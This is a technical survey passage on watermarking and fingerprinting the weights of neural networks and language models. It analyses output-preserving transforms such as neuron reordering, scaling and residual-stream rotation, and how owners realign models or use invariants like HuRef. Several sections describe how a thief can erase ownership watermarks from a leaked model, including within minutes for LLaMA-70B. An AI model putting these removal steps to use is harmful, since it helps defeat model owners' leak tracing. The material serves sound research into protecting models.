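Without position encoding inside the attention head, the score between tokens $m$ and $n$ is $x_m W_Q W_K^\top x_n^\top$. The thief can replace $W_Q$ with $W_Q P$ and $W_K$ with $W_K (P^\top)^{-1}$ for any invertible $P$, and the two changes cancel in the product. *SELF* (2025) reports a test of this on the first eight layers of OPT-1.3B, an older model with no position encoding inside its heads. The query and key weights changed substantially, but the next-token scores changed negligibly.

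Most current models use rotary position encoding, which restricts the choice of $P$. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score then depends on the distance between the tokens through a rotation matrix $R_{n-m}$:

$$x_m W_Q\, R_{n-m}\, W_K^\top x_n^\top$$

Suppose the thief multiplies $W_Q$ by $P$ and $W_K$ by $P'$. The outputs stay the same for all weights only if $P R_{\tau} P'^\top = R_{\tau}$ at every distance $\tau$. At distance zero there is no rotation, so $P'^\top$ must be $P^{-1}$. Substituting this gives $P R_{\tau} = R_{\tau} P$ at every other distance. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) uses the same steps to conclude that $P$ can rotate each pair by an extra angle and scale it, but can't mix pairs that rotate at different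 speeds. Some models leave part of each head unrotated, and $P$ can still be any invertible matrix on that part.

With rotary encoding, a head with 128 numbers has 64 pairs, so the thief can choose only 128 numbers per head instead of 16,384. Sharing keys between heads reduces the choice further. By the formula in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), a layer with 32 such heads and 8 sets of keys has 1,024 free numbers in its queries and keys, compared with 524,288 without rotary encoding or sharing.

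Rotary encoding doesn't affect the values, so the thief can still use any $C$ there. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that the complete set of output-preserving transforms for an attention layer with rotary encoding consists of reordering heads, these restricted query-key changes and value-output changes with any $C$. As with ReLU layers, a particular set of weights might allow more.

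### Rotating the whole residual stream

Many language models normalise with RMSNorm, which divides a list by its root mean square and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. If we ignore the gains for now, rotating a list before or after RMSNorm gives the same result, because rotation doesn't change the list's length and so doesn't change its root mean square. For example, (3, 4) has length 5, and RMSNorm turns it into a multiple of (0.6, 0.8). Rotating (3, 4) by about 53 degrees gives (−1.4, 4.8), which also has length 5, so RMSNorm turns it into the same multiple of (−0.28, 0.96), which is (0.6, 0.8) after the same rotation.

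Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, used this to prove that anyone can rotate a whole transformer without changing its outputs. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, so that $QQ^\top$ is the identity. The procedure has four steps:

1. Multiply the embedding matrix by $Q$, so that every token enters the residual stream as $xQ$.
2. Put $Q^\top$ in front of every matrix that reads the stream. These are $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and the first matrices of the feed-forward blocks. Each block then computes exactly what it did before.
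3. Multiply every matrix and bias that writes to the stream by $Q$. An update $z$ becomes $zQ$, and adding it gives $xQ + zQ = (x+z)Q$.
4. Put $Q^\top$ in front of the output matrix, which returns the original scores.

The additions force the thief to use the same $Q$ throughout the model, just as shortcuts force the thief to use the same $\phi$ across a chain of residual blocks. Shuffling the stream is the special case where $Q$ is a permutation.

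Each gain scales one entry of the list, so a rotation, which mixes the entries, would change the model's outputs if the gains were left in place. The thief first multiplies each row of the following weight matrices by its gain and sets the gain to 1. After the rotation, the thief can disguise this change by choosing new random gains and dividing the same rows by them.

Older models use layer normalisation, which also subtracts the list's mean. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this step singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, so rotating the list before the step generally gives a different result from rotating it afterwards. Ashkboos and colleagues move the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, which turns the model into an RMSNorm model. An examiner might notice that change of architecture, but the thief can avoid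 making it by choosing a rotation that keeps the all-equal direction fixed, since the list's mean then stays the same. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, the thief can still use any rotation of the other 4,095 dimensions.

### Feed-forward neurons stay separate

The hidden layer of a feed-forward block does have an activation function, usually GELU or SiLU. *GaugeQuant* notes that the weights can't fully absorb a rotation placed after this function. The thief can therefore reorder the hidden neurons but not mix them.

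Ordinary positive scaling fails as well. Both functions have the form $f(z) = z\,s(z)$, where $s$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 and $s(0) = 1/2$. Scaling would require two numbers $k$ and $c$ with $f(kz) = c f(z)$ for every $z$. Dividing by $z$ gives

$$k\,s(kz) = c\,s(z)$$

As $z$ approaches zero, $s(kz)$ and $s(z)$ both approach 1/2, so $c$ must equal $k$. That leaves $s(kz) = s(z)$, and because $s$ never takes the same value twice, $k$ must be 1. For example, SiLU gives 0.731 for an input of 1, but doubling the input and halving the output gives 0.881.

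Many current models have gated feed-forward layers, which bring scaling back. Such a layer computes

$$\big(f(xW_1) \circ xW_2\big)W_3$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The branch through $W_2$ has no activation function, so the thief can multiply a neuron's weights there by any number except zero and divide its outgoing weights in $W_3$ by the same number. If the gate outputs 0.5, the linear branch 6 and the outgoing weight is 2, the contribution is 6. With a factor of −3, it is 0.5 × (−18) × (−2/3), which is also 6. Negative factors work here, so the thief can flip signs too.

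Dummy neurons also work with GELU and SiLU. Because $s(a) + s(-a) = 1$, both functions satisfy $f(a) - f(-a) = a$. The six-neuron cancelling groups that Canon would miss rely on this identity.

LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and a gated feed-forward layer of 11,008 neurons. The total below counts the thief's continuous choices for this model. The thief can also reorder the heads and feed-forward neurons, which the total does not include.

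| Where | What the thief can choose | Free numbers | Mixes neurons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and outputs | An invertible matrix for each head | 16,777,216 | Yes |
| Residual stream | One rotation | 8,386,560 | Yes |
| Feed-forward linear branch | A factor for each neuron | 352,256 | No |
| Normalisation gains | A factor for each entry | 266,240 | No |
| Queries and keys | An angle and a factor for each pair | 131,072 | Within pairs |

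### Undoing a mixture

NeuronMap assumes that every neuron in the suspect model corresponds to one original neuron. In the two-neuron head above, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce these values:

| Input | Original values | Values after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (4, 3) |
| (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (7, 4) |

The two original neurons respond with (1, 3) and (2, 1). The first attacked neuron responds with (4, 7), which is not a multiple of either. NeuronMap would still pair it with the first original neuron, using a factor of 2.5, and pair the second attacked neuron with the second original, using a factor of 2. Dividing by those factors gives (1.6, 2.8) and (1.5, 2) instead of the original responses, so the verifier would read a mark from the wrong numbers.

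Li and colleagues gave up on the least-squares formula because it returned mixtures of neurons. It works better in a value layer, where the thief did mix the neurons. Solving for the matrix that turns the original values into the new ones returns $C$, which the judge can invert. If fine-tuning makes the estimate slightly wrong, the recovered values are usually only slightly wrong, because no activation function distorts them.

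A judge can find the rotation $Q$ of the residual stream from the embedding matrix. Each row belongs to a known token, and a thief who reordered the rows would have to change the model's vocabulary file to match. Every row of the suspect matrix $E_S$ is therefore the corresponding row of the original $E_0$ multiplied by $Q$. LLaMA-7B's embedding matrix has 32,000 rows, far more than the judge needs to determine a rotation in 4,096 dimensions. The best estimate is $Q = UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $E_0^\top E_S$.

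*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) also reconstructs such transforms by comparing two models' weights. It states that its list of transforms is incomplete, because some changes preserve the outputs only for particular weights.

The hidden neurons of a feed-forward layer are easier to handle. The rotation cancels before it reaches them, so each neuron still responds as one of the original neurons did, though its position may change and, in a gated layer, its response may be multiplied by a constant. Zhu and colleagues list six output-preserving transforms for models like Llama, including a rotation of the embeddings. Their relatedness test, which matches feed-forward neurons, still worked after all six.

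All these repairs for mixtures require the original model or records from it. The larger set of transforms makes the judge's work harder, but an owner who kept a copy can still recover the original weights.

### An identifier written with the same transforms

A model's owner can also use these transforms to find out which user leaked the model. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) describes how a company can give each user a functionally equivalent copy with different weights, choosing the transforms to encode the user's identity. This requires no training.

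The watermark uses three kinds of transform: reordering, scaling of the normalisation gains, and rotations inside the query-key pairs. For each kind and each place in the network, the company draws 256 random options in advance, so choosing one stores a byte. In LLaMA-7B, reordering the attention heads and the feed-forward neurons in each of the 32 layers gives an identifier of 64 bytes. Scaling adds another 64 bytes and the query-key rotations add 32, for a total of 160.

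To read a byte, the company applies each of the 256 options to its original weights and picks the one that gives the smallest mean squared difference from the leaked model. It then compares the whole message with the list of users. Only a few bytes have to match, because an unrelated message would match at least 8 of one user's 64 bytes only about twice in ten billion tries. With 100 users, the probability of a false match is about 10<sup>−8</sup>.

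Fernandez and colleagues tested 100 marked copies of LLaMA-7B, except for fine-tuning, where they used one. The table shows the share of bytes they recovered with a fast extraction that reads only 100 rows of each matrix. The figures in brackets come from extraction on the full matrices, which takes about 20 minutes.

| Transform | Tokens changed | After noise | After 3-bit rounding | After 50% pruning | After fine-tuning |
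|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 0.20% | 51.4% (99.6%) | 72.0% (100%) | 100% | 100% |
| Query-key rotation | 0.18% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scaling | 0.24% | 100% | 98.1% (100%) | 100% | 100% |
| All three | 1.77% | 60.8% (99.8%) | 70.0% (99.4%) | 100% | 100% |

Even the lowest of these figures is enough to identify the user beyond reasonable doubt. The noise had a standard deviation of 1.0, which is probably far more than the model could tolerate and still work.

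The second column shows how often the marked model and the original predicted different next tokens on Wikipedia text. This rate would be zero in exact arithmetic, but storing weights in 16 bits causes differences that accumulate. With scaling alone, 2.5% of predictions differed at the end of 1,024-token passages. A thief who transforms a large language model stored in this format causes similar changes, so its outputs stay only approximately the same.

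Writing the identifier took between 2.7 and 106 seconds on two processor cores, depending on the model and the transform, and needed no graphics card:

| Model | Reordering | Scaling | Query-key rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 3.5 s | 2.7 s | 7.4 s |
| LLaMA-13B | 7.0 s | 4.9 s | 15.8 s |
| LLaMA-30B | 19.3 s | 8.7 s | 47.3 s |
| LLaMA-70B | 37.1 s | 17.5 s | 106.0 s |

### When the user transforms the copy again

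A user who knows the method can remove the identifier by applying new transforms of the same kinds, as Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge. The company could still tell that the model is an unauthorised copy, but not who leaked it. Fernandez repeats the warning in a later thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025). Neither the paper nor the thesis gives a measured error rate for this attack, but the outcome follows from the mathematics.

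If the company identifies a user by reordering a layer, the user can shuffle that layer at random, which makes every order equally likely regardless of the one the company chose. Adding a random angle to each query-key pair hides the company's chosen angle in the same way. To remove an identifier from the scaling, the user can fold every gain into the next weights, which makes all users' copies the same apart from rounding. The user doesn't need to know the identifier or which layers carry it. At the speeds in the table, applying all three kinds of transform to LLaMA-70B would take under three minutes.

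Fernandez and colleagues argue that combining several kinds of transform helps, because if a user repeats only one kind, the company can still read the watermark from the others. This doesn't protect the company against a user who has read the paper and knows to repeat them all.

Realignment can recover a watermark like Uchida's, but it can't recover one from Fernandez and colleagues' scheme, which encodes the message in the order of the neurons. Restoring the original order would erase whatever was left of the message.

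If the user only rotates the residual stream, this does less damage to the watermark, because the company can estimate the rotation from the embeddings, undo it, and read the bytes as usual.

### Tests on language model watermarks

Researchers have published few measurements of output-preserving attacks on language model watermarks. Li and colleagues' 2023 results for RoBERTa and a small Transformer cover only reordering and possibly scaling.

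*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) reports the most informative recent test, on five models from the OLMoE, DeepSeek, Moonlight, Qwen and Gemma families with 7 to 31 billion parameters. In these mixture-of-experts models, a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts. The owner trains 64 small sets of changes to the attention weights once, then adds 16 of them to each customer's copy. The combination represents a 16-symbol code, with four possible symbols in each place.

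One verifier subtracts the original weights from the suspect model's weights and estimates how much of each of the 64 possible changes the difference contains. The estimate should be 1 for the 16 changes the owner added and 0 for the rest, with a threshold at 0.5. On untouched copies, the estimates were above 0.9998 for the added changes and about 0.0001 for the others.

After a thief's transform, the difference would consist mostly of the transform itself, so the verifier aligns the models first:

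1. Fold the normalisation gains of both models into the neighbouring weights.
2. Estimate the rotation of the residual stream from the embeddings, and undo it.
3. Match the heads by comparing $W_Q W_K^\top$ and $W_V W_O$, the products that changes inside a head leave alone.
4. Estimate each head's value matrix $C$ by least squares.

With this alignment, Liu and colleagues recovered the full code from transformed copies. The estimates were at least 0.996 for changes that the copy contained and at most 0.001 for the others. They also compressed the marked attention weights with SpinQuant, which rotates a model before rounding its weights, and recovered every code at precisions down to three bits per weight.

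Their mark survives where Fernandez and colleagues' doesn't because it slightly changes the model's behaviour, and no choice of output-preserving transforms can cancel that change. Perplexity changed by 2.3% on average, and the copies kept 96.9% of the original accuracy on four tasks. The owner also has to keep the original model secret and produce it for every check.

Liu and colleagues' other white-box verifier checks which experts the router selects when the owner enters a secret prompt. A thief can reorder the experts, along with the router's weights, without changing any output. A verifier that identifies experts by number would then check the wrong ones, so the owner would have to match the reordered experts to the originals first.

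*NSmark* (2024) tests a related attack on EmbMarker, a watermark for services that sell embeddings of whole texts. EmbMarker shifts the embeddings of texts that contain secret trigger words, and the owner checks for this shift to detect the mark. The attack applies a linear transform to the model's last-layer output. On a collection of film reviews, the shift in cosine similarity fell from 4.07 to 0.14 percentage points, close to the −0.07 of an unmarked model. The p-value rose from below 10<sup>−5</sup> to 0.01, which is still weak evidence of the mark. Unlike an output-preserving transform, this attack changes the embeddings that customers receive, but they remain useful, with accuracy dropping from 93.55% to 92.43%.

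*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full attack using permutations, scaling and invertible matrices. Guo and colleagues rate three schemes against it with ticks and crosses. They rate EmMark, which hides bits in selected weights of a compressed model, as vulnerable to all three transforms. They rate Fernandez and colleagues' scheme as vulnerable only to permutation, which contradicts Fernandez and colleagues' own account. Guo and colleagues give error rates for pruning, rounding and fine-tuning, but none for these transforms.

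Their attack also wouldn't preserve the outputs of the models they used (Llama 3, Phi-3 and Gemma), because it multiplies the queries by an arbitrary invertible matrix and these models all use rotary encoding.

### Two recent schemes with an untested weakness

Two other schemes from 2026 rely on quantities that the transforms change. Their designers tested them only against other attacks, so the account below is a prediction from the algebra.

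In *LineageMark*, Zhang, Xu and Zhu (2026) watermark models that several developers adapt one after another. A secret key selects positions in the weight matrices and gives each a plus or minus sign. The sum of the signed weights determines one bit, and a vote across many matrices decides the result. *LineageMark* tests whether 32-bit marks in three OPT models with up to 1.3 billion parameters survive fine-tuning, further watermarks, rounding and pruning.

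The key selects rows and columns by number, so shuffling the model would put other weights in those positions, and about half the bits should be wrong. Voting wouldn't help, because a thief can shuffle every matrix. OPT models use ReLU and have no rotary encoding, so the thief can also scale neurons by positive factors and apply any invertible matrix to the queries and keys. Zhang and colleagues present verification with only the key, without the original model, as an advantage. After these transforms, a developer would need a saved copy of the original to put the weights back in order.

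In *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026), the verifier takes the last token's residual stream vector at a middle layer, projects it onto a fixed set of directions, and compares the result with secret key vectors. It recovered all the bits from five watermarked models with 7 to 8 billion parameters before they were modified, and 62.5% to 100% of the bits after distillation, fine-tuning, noise, pruning or rounding.

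Rotating the residual stream would turn the list away from the fixed directions, and the verifier would read something close to noise. Ding and colleagues exclude this attack by assuming that the attacker must preserve the model's internal representations. They argue that real attackers would rather keep a model's structure intact than re-engineer it, but rotating a model takes no re-engineering. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates models to make them easier to compress to four bits, so a customer who only wanted a smaller model could scramble the mark by accident. An owner who kept the original embedding matrix could estimate the rotation and apply it to the fixed directions before reading the mark.

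## Marks built from quantities the transforms cannot change

NeuronMap, Canon and the alignment methods for transformers all undo the thief's changes before the verifier reads the mark. An owner could instead use a mark that the verifier reads only from quantities that are the same in every functionally equivalent version of the model. No output-preserving transform could then change the verifier's result.

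### Products of weights

The attack on the three-neuron network moved and rescaled the hidden neurons. But multiplying each neuron's incoming weights by its outgoing weight gives the same three products before and after:

| Neuron | Original weights (in; out) | After the attack (in; out) | Product in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2); 1 | (0.5, 1); 2 | (1, 2) |
| Second | (3, −1); −2 | (6, −2); −1 | (−6, 2) |
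| Third | (−2, 1); 4 | (−8, 4); 1 | (−8, 4) |

The scale factors cancel in the products, but reordering the neurons still reorders the products, so the verifier has to treat them as an unordered set, for example by sorting them or adding them up. The sum is (−13, 8) in both versions.

The sum also survives dummy neurons, which the set does not. The cancelling pair from earlier contributes (6, −3) and (−6, 3), which add up to zero, and so do the products of the six-neuron group that Canon would miss. There is a reason for this. ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a, so for a network $f$ with one hidden layer and no biases,

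$$f(x) - f(-x) = W'W x$$

where $W'W$ is the sum of the products. The small network outputs −5 for the input (1, 0) and 8 for (−1, 0), and the difference is −13. Anyone who can query the model can therefore work out the sum without seeing a single weight.

The same holds for any perfect invariant, meaning a quantity that never differs between functionally equivalent models. Such a quantity depends only on the function the models compute, so an owner can't write a message into it without changing some outputs, at least slightly. Fernandez and colleagues' identifiers change no outputs (apart from rounding), which is why a user can erase them without changing any either. For a deep network, calculating the invariant from outputs alone could be impractically slow, so a judge would still want the model files.

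The products are also harder to use in deeper networks. In a middle layer, they still depend on the order and scale of the neurons in the layers on either side, so the verifier has to multiply the weights of every layer from the input to the output.

### Products in a transformer

In a transformer, a mark can use shorter products of weight matrices. A thief's output-preserving changes to a head's query and key weights cancel out in $W_Q W_K^\top$, and those to its value and output weights cancel out in $W_V W_O$.

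Rotating the residual stream does change these products, since $W_Q W_K^\top$ becomes $Q^\top W_Q W_K^\top Q$. The embedding matrix $E$ rotates along with the stream, though, and multiplying by it on both sides cancels $Q$. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, used three terms of this kind:

$$E W_Q W_K^\top E^\top, \qquad E W_V W_O E^\top, \qquad E W_1 W_3 E^\top$$

In the third, $W_1$ and $W_3$ are the first and last matrices of a feed-forward layer. Zhu and colleagues infer from the published results that $W_1$ is the gate matrix in a gated layer.

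HuRef is a fingerprint, not a watermark. An owner puts a watermark in deliberately, and it can carry a name or a customer number. A fingerprint in this sense is something the model already has, so it costs no accuracy and works for models that the owner released years ago, but it holds no message. (The secret prompts that many papers also call fingerprints are a different thing. *ImF* (2025) calls those "injected" and this kind "intrinsic".)

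Zeng and colleagues observed that the direction of a language model's weights, treated as one long vector, hardly changes once pretraining has converged, even through continued pretraining and fine-tuning. Training a model with an extra loss term that pushed this direction away from the original damaged the model. Shuffling or rotating the weights changes the direction without damaging the model, so they turned to the three invariant terms.

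Publishing the terms could leak information about the weights, so the owner runs them through an encoder and an image generator and publishes the picture instead. The owner also publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check, without seeing the model, that the picture was made honestly.

### How new normalisation gains break HuRef

The three terms leave out the gains of the normalisation layers. Suppose the stream has two entries, both gains are 1, and

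$$W_Q W_K^\top = \begin{pmatrix}4&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A thief sets the gains to 2 and 0.5 and divides the matching rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ by them. The product becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&4\end{pmatrix}$$

For a token with the embedding (1, 0), HuRef's first term falls from 4 to 1, but the model still computes 4 because it multiplies by the gain of 2 on both sides.

Zhu and colleagues combined new gains with a rotation of the stream and measured how similar each term was to Llama 2 7B's. The last column gives the result of their own test, where a value near 0 means the models are related.

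| Model | Related to Llama 2? | Query-key term | Value-output term | Feed-forward term | Zhu and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.992 | below 10<sup>−300</sup> |
| LLaMA 7B | No | 0.088 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.049 |
| AmberChat | No | 0.129 | −0.009 | 0.020 | 0.941 |
| Llama 2, transformed | Yes | 0.077 | 0.091 | 0.101 | below 10<sup>−300</sup> |
| Vicuna 1.5, transformed | Yes | 0.155 | 0.093 | 0.098 | below 10<sup>−300</sup> |

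By HuRef's measure, the transformed Llama 2 is about as different from the original as an unrelated model is. HuRef separates related from unrelated models by a wide margin when the models are unaltered, so using products of weight matrices is sound, but HuRef was designed to withstand too few transforms.

The first two terms are easy to repair. If $\Gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of gains, then $E\,\Gamma\,W_Q W_K^\top\,\Gamma\,E^\top$ stays the same under both changes, and the value-output term needs a $\Gamma$ in front of $W_V$. The feed-forward term has a second weakness if $W_1$ is the gate, because a thief can multiply each neuron's weights in $W_2$ by a different number and divide its weights in $W_3$ by that number. The term contains $W_3$ but not $W_2$, so the factors don't cancel.

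### Invariance without the weights

Some fingerprints don't use the embeddings. Rotating a matrix from both sides, as in $Q^\top W_Q W_K^\top Q$, changes neither its eigenvalues nor its singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. *SELF* builds two matrices from the attention weights, one whose singular values stay the same under the transforms and one whose eigenvalues do, and stores the largest of these values from each of the first few layers.

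*REEF* compares responses instead, using a measure called centred kernel alignment. In its common linear form, this centres the responses, then multiplies the responses to each pair of inputs entry by entry and adds up the products. It then checks whether the two models give the same pattern of sums over all pairs. Reordering and rotation don't affect these sums, but uneven scaling does. In the small network, the responses to (1, 1) and (−1, 1) were (3, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 3), which give a sum of 3. Shuffling doesn't change this sum, but after the full attack the responses are (0, 1.5, 4) and (12, 0.5, 0), which give 0.75. The measure therefore suits the residual stream better than the inside of a value layer, where the thief can apply any invertible matrix.

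### Two matchings that must agree

Zhu and colleagues' test instead relies on the agreement between two matchings. Shuffling a feed-forward layer changes both matchings in the same way, so they still agree. The general aim is to find two matrices that every output-preserving transform must rearrange identically. Zhu and colleagues call this aspirational, because nobody can list all such transforms for a real model.

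They tried to cover the unlisted transforms by experiment. They took Vicuna's 32 feed-forward layers one at a time, replaced each with a randomly initialized layer twice as wide, and trained the new layer for 10,000 steps to imitate the old one on random inputs. They then compared the new layer with Llama 2's. The test still returned values below 10<sup>−170</sup> for 31 of the layers, and about 10<sup>−26</sup> for the other, whose training had gone badly. A transform that keeps the outputs but moves the neurons far from the originals may exist, but training from scratch didn't produce one.

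Zhu and colleagues also have a stricter family of tests, which give exact p-values under standard training but are less robust. The tests check whether each neuron in one model most resembles the neuron in the same position in the other. On 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, they correctly identified all 69 related pairs, including one where a model had trained on 750 billion further tokens. But a thief can defeat them by changing the layout. On the transformed Llama 2, the two main tests gave 0.517 and 0.323, which are typical values for unrelated models. The robust version works on that model, but its output has not been proven to be a true p-value. Zhu and colleagues observed only that its values were evenly spread over 141 unrelated pairs.

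Neither version shows which of two related models is the original, or whether one was copied from the other or both descend from a common ancestor. An owner needs registration dates to establish that.

### A watermark tied to an invariant

Guo and colleagues tried to put a real watermark on this footing. It uses scores between tokens, computed from the embeddings and the first layer's query and key matrices, as follows:

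1. Compute a matrix $A$ of these scores, with $t$ rows and as many columns as the residual stream has entries.
2. Pick 50 other tokens and shuffle the entries of each one's embedding row with a secret permutation.
3. Change the last $t$ entries of each shuffled row $r$ so that $A r^\top = 0$. This means solving $t$ equations for $t$ unknowns.
4. Divide the new entries by a fixed factor to make them less conspicuous, and undo the secret shuffle.

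(As printed, the first step produces one number where a whole row should be. The rest works if each draw stands for a set of tokens, so that a row of $A$ lists one token's scores with many others.)

To check a model, the owner recomputes $A$ and tests whether the products are unusually close to zero compared with those from random permutations. A token passes if, for example, it ranks in the top 20%, and the mark counts as present if at least 30 of the 50 tokens pass.

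The scores in $A$ don't depend on the layout of the stream, but the marked rows do. For example, if $A$ has the single row (2, 1, −4) and a three-entry embedding starts with 1 and 2, setting the last entry to 1 makes the product 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. If a thief swaps the first two entries of the stream, $A$ stays the same, but the embedding becomes (2, 1, 1) and the product becomes 4 + 1 − 4 = 1. Guo and colleagues therefore restore the original order first, by comparing the embedding matrix with the owner's copy. Their mark combines an invariant with this older remedy and would fail without it.

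The restoration step of Guo and colleagues handles only reordering. If the thief rotates the residual stream, each entry becomes a mixture of the original entries, and reordering cannot recover the rows, though the owner could estimate the rotation from the same two embedding matrices. The scores also omit the normalisation gains, as HuRef's first term does, so new gains would change $A$. Guo and colleagues rate their scheme as resistant to permutation, scaling and invertible matrices, but they report no tests of this.

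Within those limits the mark works well. The owner detected it in every untouched copy of Llama 3 8B, Phi-3 and Gemma 2B, and Llama 3's average score over ten tasks stayed at about 65.6. Guo and colleagues assume that 80% of the marked tokens still rank in the best 20% after fine-tuning. Under that assumption, the owner would find the mark 99.96% of the time, with a 0.007% chance of wrongly matching any of 100,000 other users. In one multi-user test on Gemma, however, only 64% of the marked tokens ranked that high. Even with the looser threshold of 28 tokens that Guo and colleagues suggest for such models, the same calculation gives a success rate of only about 91%.

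### Frequency components of filters

For convolutional networks, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning*, proposed a mark that they describe as robust to fine-tuning, scaling and permutation. They add a small module alongside the main network. It blurs its input, so that only slow changes across the picture remain, and passes the result through 256 filters of 3×3 weights. The mark consists of certain frequency components of those filters. For one input channel and an $M \times N$ picture, a component is

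$$F_{uv} = \sum_{t=0}^{2}\sum_{s=0}^{2} W_{ts}\, e^{2\pi i\left(\frac{ut}{M} + \frac{vs}{N}\right)}$$

If the input were completely flat, fine-tuning would adjust all nine weights of a channel by the same amount, because they would all multiply the same number. When $u$ is a third of $M$, the multipliers in the formula add up to zero, so adding the same amount to every weight leaves the component unchanged. With three weights in a row, for example, the real parts of the multipliers are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The weights (0.4, 0.1, −0.2) give a real part of 0.45, and adding 0.3 to each of them still gives 0.45. Actual inputs are only nearly flat after blurring, so the components move a little. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned two networks from CIFAR-100 to two other datasets, every component still matched.

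The claims about scaling and permutation are weaker than they sound. Tang and colleagues prove that multiplying a filter by $a$ multiplies its components by $a$, and that reordering the filters reorders the components. The components are therefore equivariant rather than invariant, since they change exactly as the weights do. The same is true of any weighted sum of a filter's weights. The detector provides the protection by first matching the suspect filters to the owner's and then counting the components whose cosine similarity is at least 0.995. This matching is a form of realignment and requires the owner's marked model.

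The scheme also handles only half of the attack, because it doesn't account for changes to the previous layer. Each component has one entry per input channel, in the order of the previous layer's neurons. If shuffling those neurons turns a component from (3, 1, 2) into (1, 3, 2), its similarity to the original drops to 0.71, far below the threshold. Scaling those neurons by different factors also changes the component's direction. The theorems cover only scaling the whole marked layer by one constant and reordering its own filters. The tests used only these changes, with factors of 10 and 100 and two random permutations, so the algebra guaranteed the 100% detection rates. An owner could probably handle changes to the previous layer by aligning the earlier layers first, as De Sousa Trias and colleagues do.

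With a flat input, these components have no effect on the output, so fine-tuning leaves them alone, but a thief can also change them freely. In Tang and colleagues' ablation, adding noise half as large as the module's weights left the accuracy unchanged to the last digit for both networks on all four datasets. They therefore train the model to misclassify everything when someone disturbs the module. With that addition, the noise cut AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.28% to 43.55%. The addition also lowered ResNet-18's ordinary accuracy by 2.66 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.28 on Caltech-256.

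### Does the hashed watermark survive reordering?

Yao and colleagues' hashed watermark selects weights by their position, so it almost certainly doesn't survive shuffling. By default, its filter runs for four rounds and keeps roughly one weight in sixteen, so after a thorough shuffle few of the original weights are still in the selected positions. A shuffled copy would match about 128 of the 256 bits, about twelve standard deviations below the 227 required for verification. Uneven scaling would also damage the watermark by changing the averages that the verifier takes.

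After the marked layers of a ResNet-18 were fine-tuned from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, all of the mark's bits were still correct, compared with 70.31% for Uchida's mark. An owner therefore cannot infer resistance to reordering from resistance to fine-tuning.

An owner with a saved copy could use it to put the weights back in their original order, then read the hashed mark as usual. But Yao and colleagues' guarantee that a forger succeeds with probability below 2<sup>−128</sup> assumes a fixed layout, so the judge should accept only a reference copy that the owner registered in advance.

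### What invariance costs

In principle, limiting a mark to quantities the transforms cannot change loses very little room for a message. In LLaMA-7B, one head's query and key matrices hold 1,048,576 numbers. Even without rotary encoding, their product has 1,032,192 independent ones, a loss of 1.6%. Much more is lost when a verifier summarises the product further, since it has only 128 non-zero singular values and a fingerprint carries no message.

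Summaries also make false matches more likely. Singular values are positive and usually sorted, so the lists from unrelated models tend to look alike. For example, the lists (4, 3, 2, 1) and (5, 3, 2, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.994. A verifier that compares summaries therefore needs a threshold based on many unrelated models, whereas the scores from HuRef's full products leave a wide gap between 0.13 and 0.99.

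Fine-tuning changes invariants, like any other function of the weights. If training changes $W_Q$ and $W_K$ by 1% each, their product can change by about 2%. Sorting adds another risk, because two nearly equal entries may swap places.

The most serious limit of these marks is that they are designed to survive only the transforms on the designer's list. HuRef failed when the gains changed, and a set of neuron products would change size if a thief inserted dummy neurons, as Yan and colleagues did. The newest fingerprints still rely on such lists. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) gives a proof for three kinds of permutation, and *FNF* (2026) reports a successful test on four language models after permutation followed by scaling. Neither result by itself covers a rotation of the residual stream combined with new gains.

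### Invariance or restoration

Restoring the layout has the same weakness, since a judge can only undo transforms that the alignment method allows for. But when a new transform appears, the judge can add a step to undo it, which makes the owner's existing mark readable again. An owner whose watermark relies on a quantity that the new transform changes would have to mark the model again, which doesn't help with copies already stolen. Restoration also works with ordinary marks such as Uchida's and recovers the whole message.

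The main advantage of an invariant mark should be that the judge needs only a key, with no copy of the original. But Guo and colleagues' watermark requires the original embeddings, and Tang and colleagues' requires the marked filters. An owner who has to keep those could use them to realign the model even without an invariant mark.

Fingerprints are more clearly useful because they let someone compare a suspicious model of unknown origin with many candidates, even if no owner has marked their model. Zhu and colleagues used their fingerprint to trace all 28 feed-forward layers of Llama 3.2 3B to individual layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the larger model that Meta had pruned to make it. Invariants also help with restoration. Liu and colleagues use the products inside each attention head to match the heads of two models.
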